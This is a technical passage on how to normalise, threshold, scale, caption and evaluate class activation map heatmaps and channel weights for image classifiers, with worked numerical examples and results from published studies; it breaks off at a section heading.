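Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020) found in *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* that published methods used different normalisation rules and thresholds, some of them unreported. The CutMix paper describes max normalisation, but its code uses min-max. The ACoL paper follows CAM's settings (max normalisation and a threshold of 0.2), but its code uses min-max and a threshold that Choe and colleagues could not determine. Under these differing settings, the reported share of CUB-200 images with both the right class and a good box had risen from 49.4% for CAM to 62.3% for a later method.

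When Choe and colleagues gave every method min-max normalisation, its best threshold and the same amount of tuning, none of the five later methods was a major improvement on CAM. Kim and colleagues dispute this for CUB-200, saying that all five improve on CAM there. In their main table, however, only HaS and CutMix score higher than CAM (67.85 and 66.80 with IVR, against 64.29), and the other three score lower. When negative weights are set to zero, four of the five score higher than CAM, and the fifth, ACoL, almost equals it.

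### Choosing a threshold

Zhou and colleagues drew CAM's boxes around pixels above 20% of the heatmap's maximum, and Selvaraju and colleagues used 15% for Grad-CAM. Neither threshold works reliably on other data. *A multi-weight self-matching visual explanation for CNNs on SAR images* (2025), which locates targets in radar images, got good results at 45%. At 30% the box included too much background, and no single threshold worked well for every image. *Region-CAM* (2025) also reports that its localization results depend on the threshold.

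MaxBoxAcc avoids an arbitrary threshold by using the true boxes of the test images to choose the best one. Someone who has only class labels cannot do this, so the measure overestimates performance in practice. To account for this, Murtaza, Belharbi and colleagues retested eight methods in *A Realistic Protocol for Evaluation of Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2024). They varied how the model and the threshold were chosen, but not the normalisation.

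They propose automatically generating approximate boxes for a validation set, finding the best threshold there and applying it to the test images. They tried three sources of boxes: a region proposal network, trained on boxes from other datasets to find objects of any kind; CLIP, a model trained on images with text; and Selective Search, which merges similar neighbouring regions without training. The table gives the results for CAM with a ResNet50 on CUB-200. The last two columns are the percentages of test boxes that overlap the true box by at least half.

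| Validation boxes | Average overlap with true boxes, % | Threshold from true test boxes | Threshold from validation boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawn by people | 100 | 70.40 | 69.20 |
| Region proposal network | 71.23 | 70.40 | 68.93 |
| CLIP | 68.80 | 69.76 | 67.98 |
| Selective Search | 39.98 | 61.20 | 22.79 |

With reasonably accurate boxes, the realistic threshold lowers accuracy by less than two percentage points. With Selective Search's poor boxes, accuracy falls from 61.20% to 22.79% under the same rule for choosing the model. Murtaza and colleagues conclude that noisy boxes are good enough, but these results support that only when the boxes are reasonably accurate.

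One can also choose each image's threshold from its own heatmap. Otsu's method splits the pixels into two groups so that the values within each group vary as little as possible. The split is the same under max and min-max normalisation, provided that negative values are kept. This would remove the main difficulty with sinkholes in min-max maps, but Murtaza and colleagues report that Otsu thresholds give low localization accuracy.

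People who have bounding boxes for tuning could also consider training on them. Murtaza and colleagues cite a model that was trained directly on the validation boxes and reached 94.0% on CUB-200 and 68.7% on ImageNet. CAM with its best settings reached 70.40% and 64.06%.

A threshold creates a different problem when the heatmap is used to check a classifier, because pixels below the threshold may still matter. In the map with the values 9, 1, 1 and 1, a threshold of 20% of the maximum removes the three dim cells, which hold a quarter of the total score.

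### Scaling each map separately

Choe and colleagues explain that researchers scale each map separately because the highest and lowest values differ greatly between images. This is sensible for drawing boxes, but it removes information about the total evidence for the class, which users often want when they compare maps.

Suppose the two-channel example has another class whose weights under the pooling head are 0.02 and 0.01, a hundredth of those for the class of interest. Its score is 0.03 instead of 3, and its map is 0.09, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01. After max normalisation, both classes have the same heatmap. Any map with a positive value gets a peak of 1, however little support the class has.

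This happens with photographs too. *RSI-Grad-CAM* (Lucas, Lerma and colleagues, 2022) includes a picture of a German Shepherd and a cat in which the network gave the dog a probability of 67.79% and the cat less than 1%. Both classes have clearly visible heatmaps. The maps help locate the animals, but someone who saw only the cat's heatmap could easily think the network had recognised a cat.

*Integrated feature analysis for deep learning interpretation and class activation maps* (Li, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2024) reports "dog" maps from a classifier that distinguished cats from dogs with 99% accuracy. A photograph of a cat got a brighter map than a correctly classified dog, and images of neither animal also had highlighted regions. On medical images, some scans with low confidence in a disease had more highlighted area than scans with high confidence, so a doctor who read brightness as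 severity would rank those patients wrongly.

Mucsányi and colleagues note that comparing maps across many images requires a fixed range. But if each map is scaled by its own divisor, the maps still don't share a common unit, and 0.5 on one may represent much more evidence than 0.5 on another.

### Showing how much evidence there is

The simplest remedy is to print the map's highest unscaled value next to the heatmap. With max normalisation, multiplying by this number recovers all the original values, unless a step has removed the negative ones. With min-max normalisation, the reader also needs the lowest unscaled value.

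Raw values are most useful when they are in the same units as the class score, as HiResCAM's are. Printing LIFT-CAM's raw values would not tell the reader how much any cell contributed, because they are not in those units.

To compare several classes in one photograph, one can divide all their maps by the highest value in any of them. The weak class above would then have a peak of 0.01 and look almost blank. This also works for a small group of images, though one very strong map will darken all the others.

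Li and colleagues take the scale from a whole dataset. They find the 10th and 90th percentiles of the values over many images, $P_{10}$ and $P_{90}$, and apply the same function to every map:

$$\sigma(L) = \tanh(\alpha L + \beta), \qquad \alpha = \frac{\tanh^{-1}0.9 - \tanh^{-1}0.1}{P_{90} - P_{10}}$$

The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, flattens out towards −1 and 1, so extreme values stay distinguishable without stretching the scale. Negative values remain in the map. The purpose of $\beta$ is apparently to place $P_{10}$ at 0.1 and $P_{90}$ at 0.9, which requires

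$$\beta = \frac{P_{90}\tanh^{-1}0.1 - P_{10}\tanh^{-1}0.9}{P_{90} - P_{10}}.$$

The paper prints a different $\beta$, which would place them at −0.9 and −0.1. Both versions allow comparisons between images because they apply the same function to every map, but neither maps zero to zero. With $P_{10} = -1$ and $P_{90} = 3$, the formula above displays a neutral cell at 0.42, so the colour scale has to mark where zero is.

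To test the shared scale, Li and colleagues calculated the correlation between the sum of each map and the class's logit across images. A correlation of 1 means the two rise and fall together exactly. The pixel-wise version uses HiResCAM's formula.

| Dataset | Grad-CAM, separate scales | Grad-CAM, shared scale | Pixel-wise, separate scales | Pixel-wise, shared scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.892 | 0.999 | 0.891 | 0.999 |
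| Cats and dogs | 0.754 | 0.995 | 0.686 | 0.999 |
| Breast ultrasound | 0.532 | 1.000 | 0.532 | 1.000 |
| Handwritten digits | −0.678 | −0.811 | 0.545 | 0.999 |

The improvement is real, but correlations near 1 are less impressive than they look. For a linear head, the sum of a HiResCAM map equals the logit minus the bias, so a scale that preserves the sums should give a correlation close to 1. The test also does not measure location, so moving all the brightness to the wrong corner would not change the result.

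The results on the digits show that a shared scale can't repair bad channel weights. Grad-CAM's maps got dimmer as the logit rose, and the shared scale strengthened this relationship. The pixel-wise maps of the same network didn't have this problem, which suggests that averaging the gradients caused it.

*Keep CALM and Improve Visual Feature Attribution* avoids the scaling step by changing the network. The paper argues that a normalised CAM value is hard to put into words because it is a cell's score before softmax, relative to the highest such score in the image. In the paper's model, CALM, each cell's value is the joint probability that the evidence was at that location and that the image belongs to the class. The values add up to the class probability, so the map for a class with a probability of 1% sums to 0.01. CALM needs a different training method, loses some classification accuracy,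 and cannot explain a network that is already in use.

### The order of ReLU, enlargement and scaling

Grad-CAM applies the ReLU to the coarse map and then enlarges it by bilinear interpolation. Reversing these steps changes the edges of the highlighted region. In the two-channel example with the fully connected head, Grad-CAM's sum before the ReLU is −3.5 in the top left cell and 0.5 in its neighbours. If the ReLU comes first, the brightness fades to zero over the full distance from a neighbour's centre to the centre of the top left cell. If the enlargement comes first, the interpolated values fall below zero after an eighth of that distance, and the ReLU sets the rest to zero.

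The ReLU must come before min-max normalisation, because min-max normalisation leaves no negative values for the ReLU to remove. At the 15% threshold used by Selvaraju and colleagues, a map with values −1, 0, 0.1 and 0.4 keeps three of its four cells after min-max normalisation without a prior ReLU, but only two after max normalisation.

Scaling the heatmap after enlarging it is safest. When a 14×14 grid is enlarged to 224×224 pixels, the nearest pixel centres are normally half a pixel from the cell centres in each direction, so an isolated peak scaled to 1 beforehand shrinks to about 0.94.

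### Maps without positive values

Suppose every cell counts against the class and the values are −4, −3, −3 and −1. The ReLU turns them all into zeros, and both max and min-max normalisation then divide zero by zero. Without the ReLU, min-max normalisation gives 0, 0.33, 0.33 and 1, so the weakest evidence against the class looks like strong evidence for it. Max normalisation without the ReLU is worse, because it divides by −1, which gives 4, 3, 3 and 1 and makes the cell with the strongest evidence against the class the brightest.

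A map can also be positive but uniform, with a value of 1 in every cell. Max normalisation handles this case, while min-max normalisation again divides by zero.

The usual protection against division by zero is to add a small number $\varepsilon$ to the denominator. Lucas and colleagues used $\varepsilon = 10^{-8}$ with min-max normalisation. If the map's range also equals $\varepsilon$, the brightest pixel reaches only 0.5. They call a heatmap dark if its brightest pixel is below that value. Grad-CAM's map was too faint to see for a photograph of guitar picks that the network classified with a probability of 100%. The gradients had vanished, but a reader would naturally take the blank map to mean a lack of evidence.

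Dividing by a range of $10^{-10}$ is no problem in itself, since 32-bit numbers go down to about $10^{-38}$, but adding $10^{-8}$ to that range darkens the map. Lucas and colleagues treat this added constant, $\varepsilon$, as a setting to adjust by trial and error. A better approach is to use logits, whose gradients don't vanish when the softmax saturates, and to add nothing to the denominator unless the range is exactly zero. The software can then report whether the map was all negative, uniform or zero from the start, instead of showing the same blank picture for all three. A tiny range should still trigger a warning, because scaling it up may also magnify rounding errors.

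### Colours and captions

The same colour can mean opposite things in different heatmaps. In the first figure of the Grad-CAM paper, Selvaraju and colleagues use red for high scores in the Grad-CAM panels but blue for the evidence in the neighbouring maps, which they made by covering parts of the image.

Mid-scale values can be just as misleading. *Deep interpretable architecture for plant diseases classification* (2019) applied min-max normalisation to the maps of several methods and plotted the distribution of their values. Grad-CAM's values clustered near 0, while those from two versions of LRP centred on 0.5, probably because LRP maps contain both positive and negative values, so values near zero end up in the middle after normalisation. A pixel at 0.5 would then be irrelevant in an LRP map but have half the peak value in a Grad-CAM map.

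For a map with both positive and negative values, it is better to divide by the largest absolute value and use a colour scale with two hues that meet in a neutral colour at zero. This division leaves a map with the values −1, 0, 0.1 and 0.4 unchanged. The −1 cell, which is evidence against the class, gets the strongest colour, and the 0 cell gets the neutral one.

A caption should give the class with its logit and probability, the method and layer, and any step that removed negative values. It should also state the normalisation rule, whether other images or classes share the scale, and the highest and lowest values before scaling. If the picture includes a box or an outline, the caption needs the threshold and how the authors chose it. For the two-channel example with the fully connected head and the rival class $d$, it could read:

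> This heatmap shows HiResCAM for class $c$ (logit 10, probability 0.73) at the last convolutional layer, without a ReLU. Its values ranged from 0 to 8 logit points before being divided by the map's own maximum. Black is zero.

A reader can then work out that a cell displayed at 0.125 added one point to the score.

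## Reading a weighted channel sum as a class detector

A colour scale and a good caption show how bright each cell of a heatmap is, but whether a bright cell means that the network detected the class there depends on where the channel weights came from.

### The weights as a template

Take one cell and list the activations of all the channels there as a vector $a_{ij}$. The channel weights form a vector $\alpha$ of the same length. Before the final ReLU, the map's value in that cell is their dot product:

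$$L_{ij} = \sum_k \alpha_k A^k_{ij} = \alpha \cdot a_{ij} = \lVert\alpha\rVert\,\lVert a_{ij}\rVert\cos\theta_{ij}$$

The weights act as a template for the pattern of channel activations that counts towards the class. Each cell's value in the map is the sum of its activations multiplied by these weights. In the two-channel example with the pooling head, the template is (2, 1). The top left cell has activations (4, 1) and gets 2×4 + 1×1 = 9, while the other cells have (0, 1) and get 1.

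A high value can come from a good match (a small angle $\theta$) or just from large activations. A cell with activations (0, 9) would also get 9, although channel 1 is inactive there.

If the head consists of global average pooling and one linear layer, the template is the network's own classifier for that class and is the same for every image. The value in a cell is then exactly the class score, excluding the bias, that the head would give if every cell had the same activations as this one. With (4, 1) in all four cells, the channel means are 4 and 1, and the score is 2×4 + 1×1 = 9.

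Even this template isn't a complete detector. Training adjusts it using the mean over the whole image, so it can also give high values to the grass that often surrounds a cow. It also has no fixed threshold for detecting the class, because the prediction depends on how the other classes score.

*CAM Back Again* (2024) interprets the linear layer's weights as showing how important each channel should be for predicting a class correctly. This reading is reasonable for comparing classes on one channel, but comparing channels also requires their activations.

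### Templates that change with the image

Selvaraju and colleagues describe Grad-CAM's weight as a "partial linearization" of the layers after the feature maps. With a nonlinear head, the template therefore has to be recomputed for each image.

Suppose channel 1 responds to a car's wheels and channel 2 to its grille, and the head takes whichever has the larger mean:

$$y = \max(m_1, m_2) = m_2 + \mathrm{ReLU}(m_1 - m_2)$$

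The template is proportional to (1, 0) in a side view, where $m_1$ is larger, and to (0, 1) in a front view. Each template works for its own photograph, but applying the side-view template to a front view without visible wheels gives a blank map, however high the car's score is.

A linear head that depends on location causes a different problem. With the fully connected head of the two-channel example, the gradients are the same for every image, so Grad-CAM's template is always (−1, 0.5), which doesn't capture how the classifier's weights vary by location. XGrad-CAM's template depends on the activations, and is (2, 0.5) for the original ones. If the 4 in channel 1 moves to the bottom right corner, the score falls from 10 to −24 + 2 = −22, and the template becomes (−6, 0.5). The old template would still give 8.5 in the cell with the 4, as if the class were as strongly present as before.

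### Freezing the weights

Whether a template detects a class beyond the image it came from is testable:

1. Compute the channel weights for the class on a set of training images and average them.
2. Apply the averaged weights to the feature maps of new images, without computing new gradients. Include images that don't contain the class, especially ones of similar classes.
3. Measure how often an image with the class gets a higher peak than an image without it, using unscaled values.
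4. In images with the class, check whether the bright cells lie on the object.
5. Compare the results with those of a template for a similar class and of equal weights for all channels.

If the network ends in global average pooling and a linear layer, the mean of the map equals the class score minus the bias, so ranking images by this mean gives the same order as ranking them by class score. For other heads, we can only find out whether the two rankings match by running the experiment.

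The closest published results concern embedding networks, which turn an image into a vector so that similar images get similar vectors. These networks have no class scores, so Grad-CAM has no obvious output to differentiate. *Adapting Grad-CAM for Embedding Networks* (2020) computes channel weights on the training images. For a test image, the method finds the training image with the nearest vector and reuses that image's weights.

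In *Generalizing GradCAM for Embedding Networks*, Bachhawat (2024) instead uses the dot product of the network's output and a reference vector as the class score. The reference is either the image's own vector or the average vector for its class. His ResNet-50 ends in average pooling and a linear layer, so the class average gives one fixed template for the whole class. He trained the network on 100 of the bird species in CUB-200 and tested it on the other 100. The table gives the average share of each heatmap that falls inside the bird's box and inside its outline. The last column gives the share of images whose heatmap produced an acceptable box.

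| Source of the weights | Inside box, uniform map | Inside box, heatmap | Inside outline, uniform map | Inside outline, heatmap | Acceptable boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest training image | 0.543 | 0.643 | 0.275 | 0.416 | 0.797 |
| The image's own vector | 0.522 | 0.776 | 0.274 | 0.543 | 0.776 |
| Class average | 0.522 | 0.789 | 0.274 | 0.551 | 0.768 |

The first row comes from the earlier paper. Its uniform baseline is slightly different, so the two setups probably weren't identical. Using only the top 50 channels raised the scores for the borrowed weights to 0.760 inside the box and 0.534 inside the outline.

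The class template located birds about as well as a template made for each image, so freezing the weights did little harm here. This is good evidence that frozen weights can locate an object. But every photograph in CUB-200 shows a bird, and these measures don't include images of the wrong species. A template for birds in general could do just as well, so the results are weak evidence that frozen weights detect a particular class.

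### Matching channels to concepts

People often explain a class template through its channels, and each claim in such an explanation needs its own evidence. For example, they might say that one channel detects snow, that snow matters to "ski resort", and that the weighted sum therefore detects ski resorts. A channel can detect snow even if the head doesn't use it to score "ski resort", and a channel can matter to that score without matching anything people have a word for. The weighted sum can also detect the class when none of its channels has a clear meaning.

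Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, developed a test for whether a channel detects a concept. They used Broden, a collection of images in which people had labelled objects, parts, materials, textures and scenes, with colour labels added automatically. For each channel, they found the threshold that only 0.5% of its activations exceed across the whole collection. They then enlarged each feature map, marked the region above the threshold and compared it with the labelled region for each concept:

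$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum |M_k \cap L_c|}{\sum |M_k \cup L_c|}$$

Here $M_k$ is the marked region for channel $k$, $L_c$ is the labelled region for concept $c$, and the sums run over images. IoU stands for intersection over union. A channel counts as a detector if its IoU with some concept is above 0.04, and it is named after the concept with the highest IoU.

That threshold is low. If the marked and labelled regions had the same area, an IoU of 0.04 would mean that only about 8% of each region overlapped the other. The threshold is still well above chance, since a randomly placed region covering 0.5% of the pixels would have an expected IoU of at most about 0.005. The marked region is small by design, so even a channel that responds perfectly to something large, such as sky, can't get a high IoU.

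Bau and colleagues also asked people to judge the channels' names. Raters agreed on a meaning for 194 of the 256 channels in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on scenes. For these channels, they accepted 71% of the automatic names and 91% of the names written by people. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%, partly because Broden has few names for simple patterns.

Bau, Zhu and colleagues applied a similar procedure to a VGG-16 that classifies 365 kinds of scene in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020). They marked the top 1% of activations and used a segmentation model to label 1,825 concepts. The 512 channels of the last convolutional layer matched 51 objects, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. Some concepts, including "airplane" and "head", each matched several channels.

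Channel 150, one of the airplane channels, had an IoU of only 9%. But thresholding its peak activation separated ImageNet's two airplane classes from the other classes with a balanced accuracy of 85.6%, even though the network's training labels had not included airplanes. This is strong evidence that the channel responds to airplanes, but it can also be active when no airplane is present. If the error rate were the same for images with and without airplanes, and 2 in 1,000 images contained an airplane, only about 1% of the images above the threshold would contain one.

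*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) is more sceptical. It points out that even the best examples in *Network Dissection* have an IoU of at most 30%, that few channels exceed 4% even in the ResNet, and that only about a quarter of the concepts match any channel. Its most serious objection is that a match doesn't show whether the network uses the channel for that concept.

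Longer names don't answer this objection. *Detection Accuracy for Evaluating Compositional Explanations of Units* (2021) describes a search that combines concepts with logical operators and keeps the formulas with the highest IoU. Because the search also keeps the best shorter formulas, allowing more concepts can never lower the best IoU, so a higher IoU may reflect only the larger choice of formulas.

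### Removing channels to see which classes suffer

Bau and colleagues tested whether a channel matters to a class by setting channels of the scene classifier to zero, much as Ablation-CAM does, and measuring how well the network could still tell that class from all the others (chance is 50%). They ranked the channels on training images and measured the effects on validation images. The four most important channels for "ski resort" detected snow, mountains, houses and trees.

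| Channels removed | Accuracy for "ski resort", % | Accuracy over all 365 classes, % |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4 | 53.3 |
| 4 most important for "ski resort" | 64.0 | not given |
| 20 most important for "ski resort" | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| The other 492 | 77.7 | 2.1 |

The same pattern held for the other scenes. Removing each class's 20 most important channels reduced its accuracy to 53.0% on average, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 percentage points. A class in this network therefore depends mostly on about 4% of the layer's channels.

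*Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) found that removing one channel can sharply reduce accuracy for a single class, and that a channel's class selectivity predicts its importance to specific classes reasonably well. Earlier work had suggested that highly selective channels might harm the network. The paper argues that the results are compatible because a channel can be vital to one class while having little effect on overall accuracy.

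Li and colleagues ranked channels by their average weighted activation over a dataset and blocked all but the top-ranked ones. A cat-and-dog classifier had 96.2% accuracy with only the top 5% of its channels, compared with 98.5% with all of them. With only the other 95%, its accuracy was 50.7%, about the same as guessing. On ImageNet, they had to keep 25% of the channels to reach 68.9% accuracy, compared with 70.6% with all of them. One class can therefore need a much smaller share of the channels than a thousand classes do.

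Removing a channel shows whether the network depends on it, but not whether the channel's name explains why. If the snow channel also responds to white walls, setting it to zero removes both signals. Bau and colleagues found that the channels with the clearest names tended to be important to many classes, so an easily named channel may do little to indicate which class the network will predict.

### Explanations from named channels

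The journal version of Grad-CAM combines channel names with channel weights to explain a prediction in words. It takes the names from Network Dissection, with an IoU threshold of 0.05, and lists the five channels with the highest Grad-CAM weights and the five with the lowest. For a photograph of a bookstore, the highest-weighted channels had names such as "book" and "shelf", while the lowest included "sky", "road" and "car". For a photograph classified as "elevator door", the list left out doors because the door channels didn't pass the IoU threshold.

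Such a list mixes information about the class with information about the photograph. If the sky channel is inactive in the bookstore photograph, its negative weight has no effect on the score. The weights can also have the wrong sign. With the fully connected head, channel 1 of the two-channel example would appear as evidence against the class, although it supplies most of the score. Ranking channels by their contributions would avoid both problems for a linear head.

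### One channel, several meanings

Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, challenged the practice of labeling each channel with a single concept. They represented each concept by a combination of channels and found that most concepts need several channels, and that many channels help represent more than one concept.

Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, show how a channel's role can differ between classes. Their method, CRP, extends LRP's backward sharing of the class score. At a chosen layer, CRP keeps only the shares, or relevance, of channel $k$ and continues down to the pixels:

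$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}\,\delta_{jk}\,R_j$$

Here $R_j$ is the relevance of neuron $j$, $z_{ij}$ is what neuron $i$ adds to the input of neuron $j$, and $z_j$ is the total input to neuron $j$. The factor $\delta_{jk}$ is 1 if neuron $j$ belongs to channel $k$ and 0 otherwise. In lower layers, the usual LRP rule applies. The result is a heatmap for one channel and one class. The maps for all the channels in the layer add up to the ordinary LRP map.

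CRP shows where a channel's evidence lies. To find out what the channel responds to, Achtibat and colleagues look at the images where it is most relevant for a class, rather than those where it is most active. For a bird called a northern flicker, the ordinary heatmap mainly highlighted the head. CRP showed that two channels for dotted patterns, mostly on the body, were also highly relevant, along with channels for red spots and black eyes. The researchers acknowledge that these channel descriptions are their own interpretations of the example images.

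In a VGG-16, channel 361 responded to thin white strokes. For "safe", "whistle", "mop" and several other ImageNet classes, the strokes were watermarks. For "puma" they were whiskers, and for "spiderweb" they were the web. The label "watermark channel" would therefore fit only some of the classes that use it, and deleting the channel to remove the watermark bias could harm performance on the classes that use it legitimately.

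Channels with similar activation maps can also have weights of opposite sign. Several channels in another layer responded to buttons and had partly similar activation maps on the same photographs. For "remote control", the two channels for round buttons had positive weights and the one for keyboard keys had a negative weight. For "laptop", the signs were nearly reversed. Merging these channels because they are active in the same places would lose the information that separates the two classes.

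Achtibat and colleagues tested whether this extra detail helps people. They trained two classifiers, one of which relied on a black border around the image. They then showed participants an explanation from one of several methods and asked whether the border had influenced the prediction.

| Explanation | Border used, correctly recognised, % | Border not used, correctly recognised, % |
|---|---|---|
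| CRP with example images | 89.1 | 72.6 |
| Grad-CAM | 74.9 | 52.6 |
| Integrated Gradients | 53.7 | 49.7 |

With Grad-CAM, participants detected the border's influence fairly often but were close to guessing when the border had no influence. Those who saw Integrated Gradients were the most confident, although their results were the worst, and participants rated CRP as the least clear. Participants also knew which flaw to look for, so an auditor looking for an unknown bias would have a harder job.

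### Mixing the channels

A weighted sum can be a sound summary of a layer even if its individual weights have no stable meaning. To see this, mix the channels at every cell with an invertible matrix $M$, so that the new activations are $b = Ma$, and let the head begin by undoing the mixing. The network computes the same scores as before. By the chain rule, every cell's gradient vector changes from $g$ to $M^{-\top}g$, where $M^{-\top}$ is the transpose of the inverse. Averaging over cells gives $\alpha' = M^{-\top}\alpha$, so

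$$\alpha' \cdot b = \alpha^\top M^{-1} M a = \alpha \cdot a.$$

Grad-CAM's map therefore stays the same in every cell, while the channels and their weights change.

In the two-channel example, let the new channel 1 be the sum of the two old channels and leave channel 2 as it is:

$$B^1 = A^1 + A^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad B^2 = A^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

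With the pooling head, the weights change from (2, 1) to (2, −1), and the map is still 9, 1, 1 and 1. Channel 2 has the same feature map as before, but its weight is now negative because the new channel 1 already includes channel 2, so the head subtracts it. Channel 2 can therefore support the class in one network and oppose it in another, even when the two networks' scores match on every image.

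Not all methods share this property. The table uses the fully connected head and gives the cells in reading order, before any final ReLU.

| Method | Original channels | Mixed channels |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | −3.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | −3.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 |
| HiResCAM | 8, 0, 1, 1 | 8, 0, 1, 1 |
| Grad-CAM⁺ | 2.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 4.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5 |
| XGrad-CAM | 8.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 4, 2, 2, 2 |
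| LIFT-CAM | 34, 2, 2, 2 | 26, 10, 10, 10 |
| LayerCAM | 8, 0, 1, 1 | 10, 0, 1, 7 |

Doubling one channel and halving its outgoing weights is a simple case of mixing, and it leaves XGrad-CAM's map unchanged. Mixing channels more generally can change the map, because XGrad-CAM averages each channel's gradients using that channel's own activations. It can also change the maps from Grad-CAM⁺ and LayerCAM, because they remove negative gradients channel by channel. The maps from these methods are therefore reliable only if the network's original channels divide up the evidence better than a mixture of them would.

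There is evidence that individual channels are more likely to match concepts than arbitrary directions in the same layer. Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation to the 256 channels of AlexNet's last convolutional layer. The number of distinct concepts with a matching channel fell by 80%, although a head that undoes the rotation would classify every image as before. Smaller rotations caused smaller losses. If all directions were equally likely to match a concept, rotating the channels should have made little difference.

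This result comes from one layer of one network, and the strength of the effect may vary. Bau and colleagues found far fewer concept detectors in a version of the network trained with batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training. They suggest that batch normalisation lets the network rotate its channels more easily as it learns.

The rotation test is compatible with Fong and Vedaldi's findings, because channels can match concepts much better than random directions while the best direction for a particular concept still combines several channels. A user can therefore rely on a Grad-CAM or HiResCAM map, as far as the method allows, without naming any channel. To explain the map through one channel, the user needs evidence that the channel's name fits, that the channel is active in the photograph and that it affects the class score.

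### Concept vectors as templates

One can also learn a direction for each concept from examples and use it as the template. Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026), in *ConEx*, do this automatically. A language model proposes visual attributes for each class, such as "yellow beak", and a segmentation model finds them in the images. For each concept $k$, they average the activations of 100 segments that show it and subtract the average for 100 segments that show other concepts. Averaging this difference over the grid gives one weight per channel, $v_h$. The concept map for an image is

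$$M_k = \min\Big(1,\ \frac{\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\sum_h v_h A^h\big)}{r_k + \epsilon}\Big),$$

where $r_k$ is the highest value that the same weighted sum reaches on the average of the positive examples, and $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. Elisha and colleagues credit an earlier method, Visual-TCAV, with the pooling step, but it needs people to collect example images for each concept.

Suppose the positive examples average to the feature maps of the two-channel example, and the negative examples average to the same map for channel 2 but leave channel 1 inactive. The difference is then $A^1$ for the first channel and zero for the second, which gives weights of (1, 0) and a reference of 4. If channel 1 reaches only 2 in a new photograph, the concept map peaks at 0.5. Scaling the map by its own maximum would raise the peak to 1 and hide the weaker match.

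A fixed reference makes photographs comparable for the same concept. It may not make different concepts comparable, since each has its own reference, and the values aren't in points of the class score. Like LIFT-CAM, the template also fails the rescaling test, because doubling a channel's activations also doubles its weight, so its part of the sum becomes four times as large.

The concept map shows where the concept appears, whether or not it matters to the class. In ConEx, Elisha and colleagues therefore multiply the map by a weighted sum of LRP maps for the class. They then mask the concept and weight it in the final heatmap by the relative fall in the class's probability. For a ResNet50 on ImageNet, ConEx had an insertion score of 59.11, compared with 54.81 for Grad-CAM (higher is better), and a deletion score of 8.49, compared with 12.74 (lower is better). These tests resemble the way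 ConEx weights its concepts, because both mask parts of the image and track the class's probability.

The concept vectors seem to help even with a different relevance map. When Elisha and colleagues replaced LRP with Grad-CAM, insertion was 58.68 and deletion 8.92, close to the full method's 59.21 and 8.34 in the same experiment. In a study with 58 participants, people shown a highlighted concept chose the matching explanation from five candidates 72% of the time with ConEx and 58% with ACE, an older method that finds concepts by clustering image segments.

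To check the vectors themselves, Elisha and colleagues measured their cosine similarity to new segments containing the concept, which averaged 0.68 for the ResNet50 and 0.53 for ACE. This shows the vectors fit new examples, but the average leaves out segments without the concept, so it doesn't measure false positives. A vector for "yellow beak" that also matches yellow flowers could still score well.

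## Testing channel weights and heatmaps against the model

A heatmap can look right and still misrepresent what the network computed. Researchers test the channel weights by removing channels, and the finished map by masking parts of the photograph. They also randomise the network's parameters to test whether the map depends on what the network learned. Comparing the map with a box around the object tests only whether the map is bright in the right place.

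### Removing channels by weight

If a method's channel weights are right, removing its highest-ranked channels should lower the class score faster than removing channels at random. To test this, one sets the channels to zero one by one, from the highest-ranked down, without restoring any, and records the score after each step. One then repeats this with several random orders for comparison. Only the order of the channels matters, so errors from enlarging or normalising the heatmap can't affect the result.

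The channel ranking has to use points of the class score as its unit. Grad-CAM and XGrad-CAM weights apply to each unit of activation, so one first multiplies each weight by the channel's total activation. LIFT-CAM and Ablation-CAM weights already measure whole channels.

In the two-channel example with the fully connected head, the channels contribute 8 and 2 points:

| Order of removal | Full score | One channel removed | Both removed |
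|---|---|---|---|
| Channel 1 first (XGrad-CAM, LIFT-CAM, Ablation-CAM) | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Channel 2 first (Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++) | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| Average of the two orders | 10 | 5 | 0 |

Grad-CAM's totals for the two channels are −4 and 2, and ranking the channels by them does worse than chance. Grad-CAM++ has totals of 0.8 and 1.33, and its ranking does equally badly, although its map is brightest in the correct cell. XGrad-CAM ranks the channels correctly but highlights the top right cell, which has no effect on the score. The weights and the map therefore need separate tests.

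Dhamdhere and colleagues ran a test of this kind with filters ranked by conductance. On average, removing 3.7 filters was enough to change the network's prediction. With filters ranked by internal influence, removing the top ten changed the prediction for only 5 of 100 images. Internal influence ignores activations, so it can rank a barely active filter highly. Ranking channels by raw Grad-CAM weights carries the same risk.

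*Neuron Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2020) found that removing the 30 filters with the highest Shapley values destroyed Inception-v3's accuracy on ImageNet. This ranking covers the whole model, so the result doesn't test the weights for a particular class. Bau and colleagues came closer to such a test by removing the 20 most important channels for each scene, but they ranked the channels by the measured loss of accuracy rather than by a heatmap method's weights.

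*Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) has a good random control. For 3,000 ImageNet images, it removes a set of channels that support the prediction, recalculates each heatmap method's faithfulness score from the network's output, and divides the result by the intact network's score. This ratio was between 0.36 and 0.43 for Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, Score-CAM and LIFT-CAM. Removing random sets of the same size gave a ratio of about 0.995, so the number of channels removed can't explain the fall. The procedure selects the channels greedily, without using any method's weights, so it can't show which method's weights are best.

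The early part of a removal curve is the most useful, because the activations become less realistic with every channel removed.

### Masking the photograph with the heatmap

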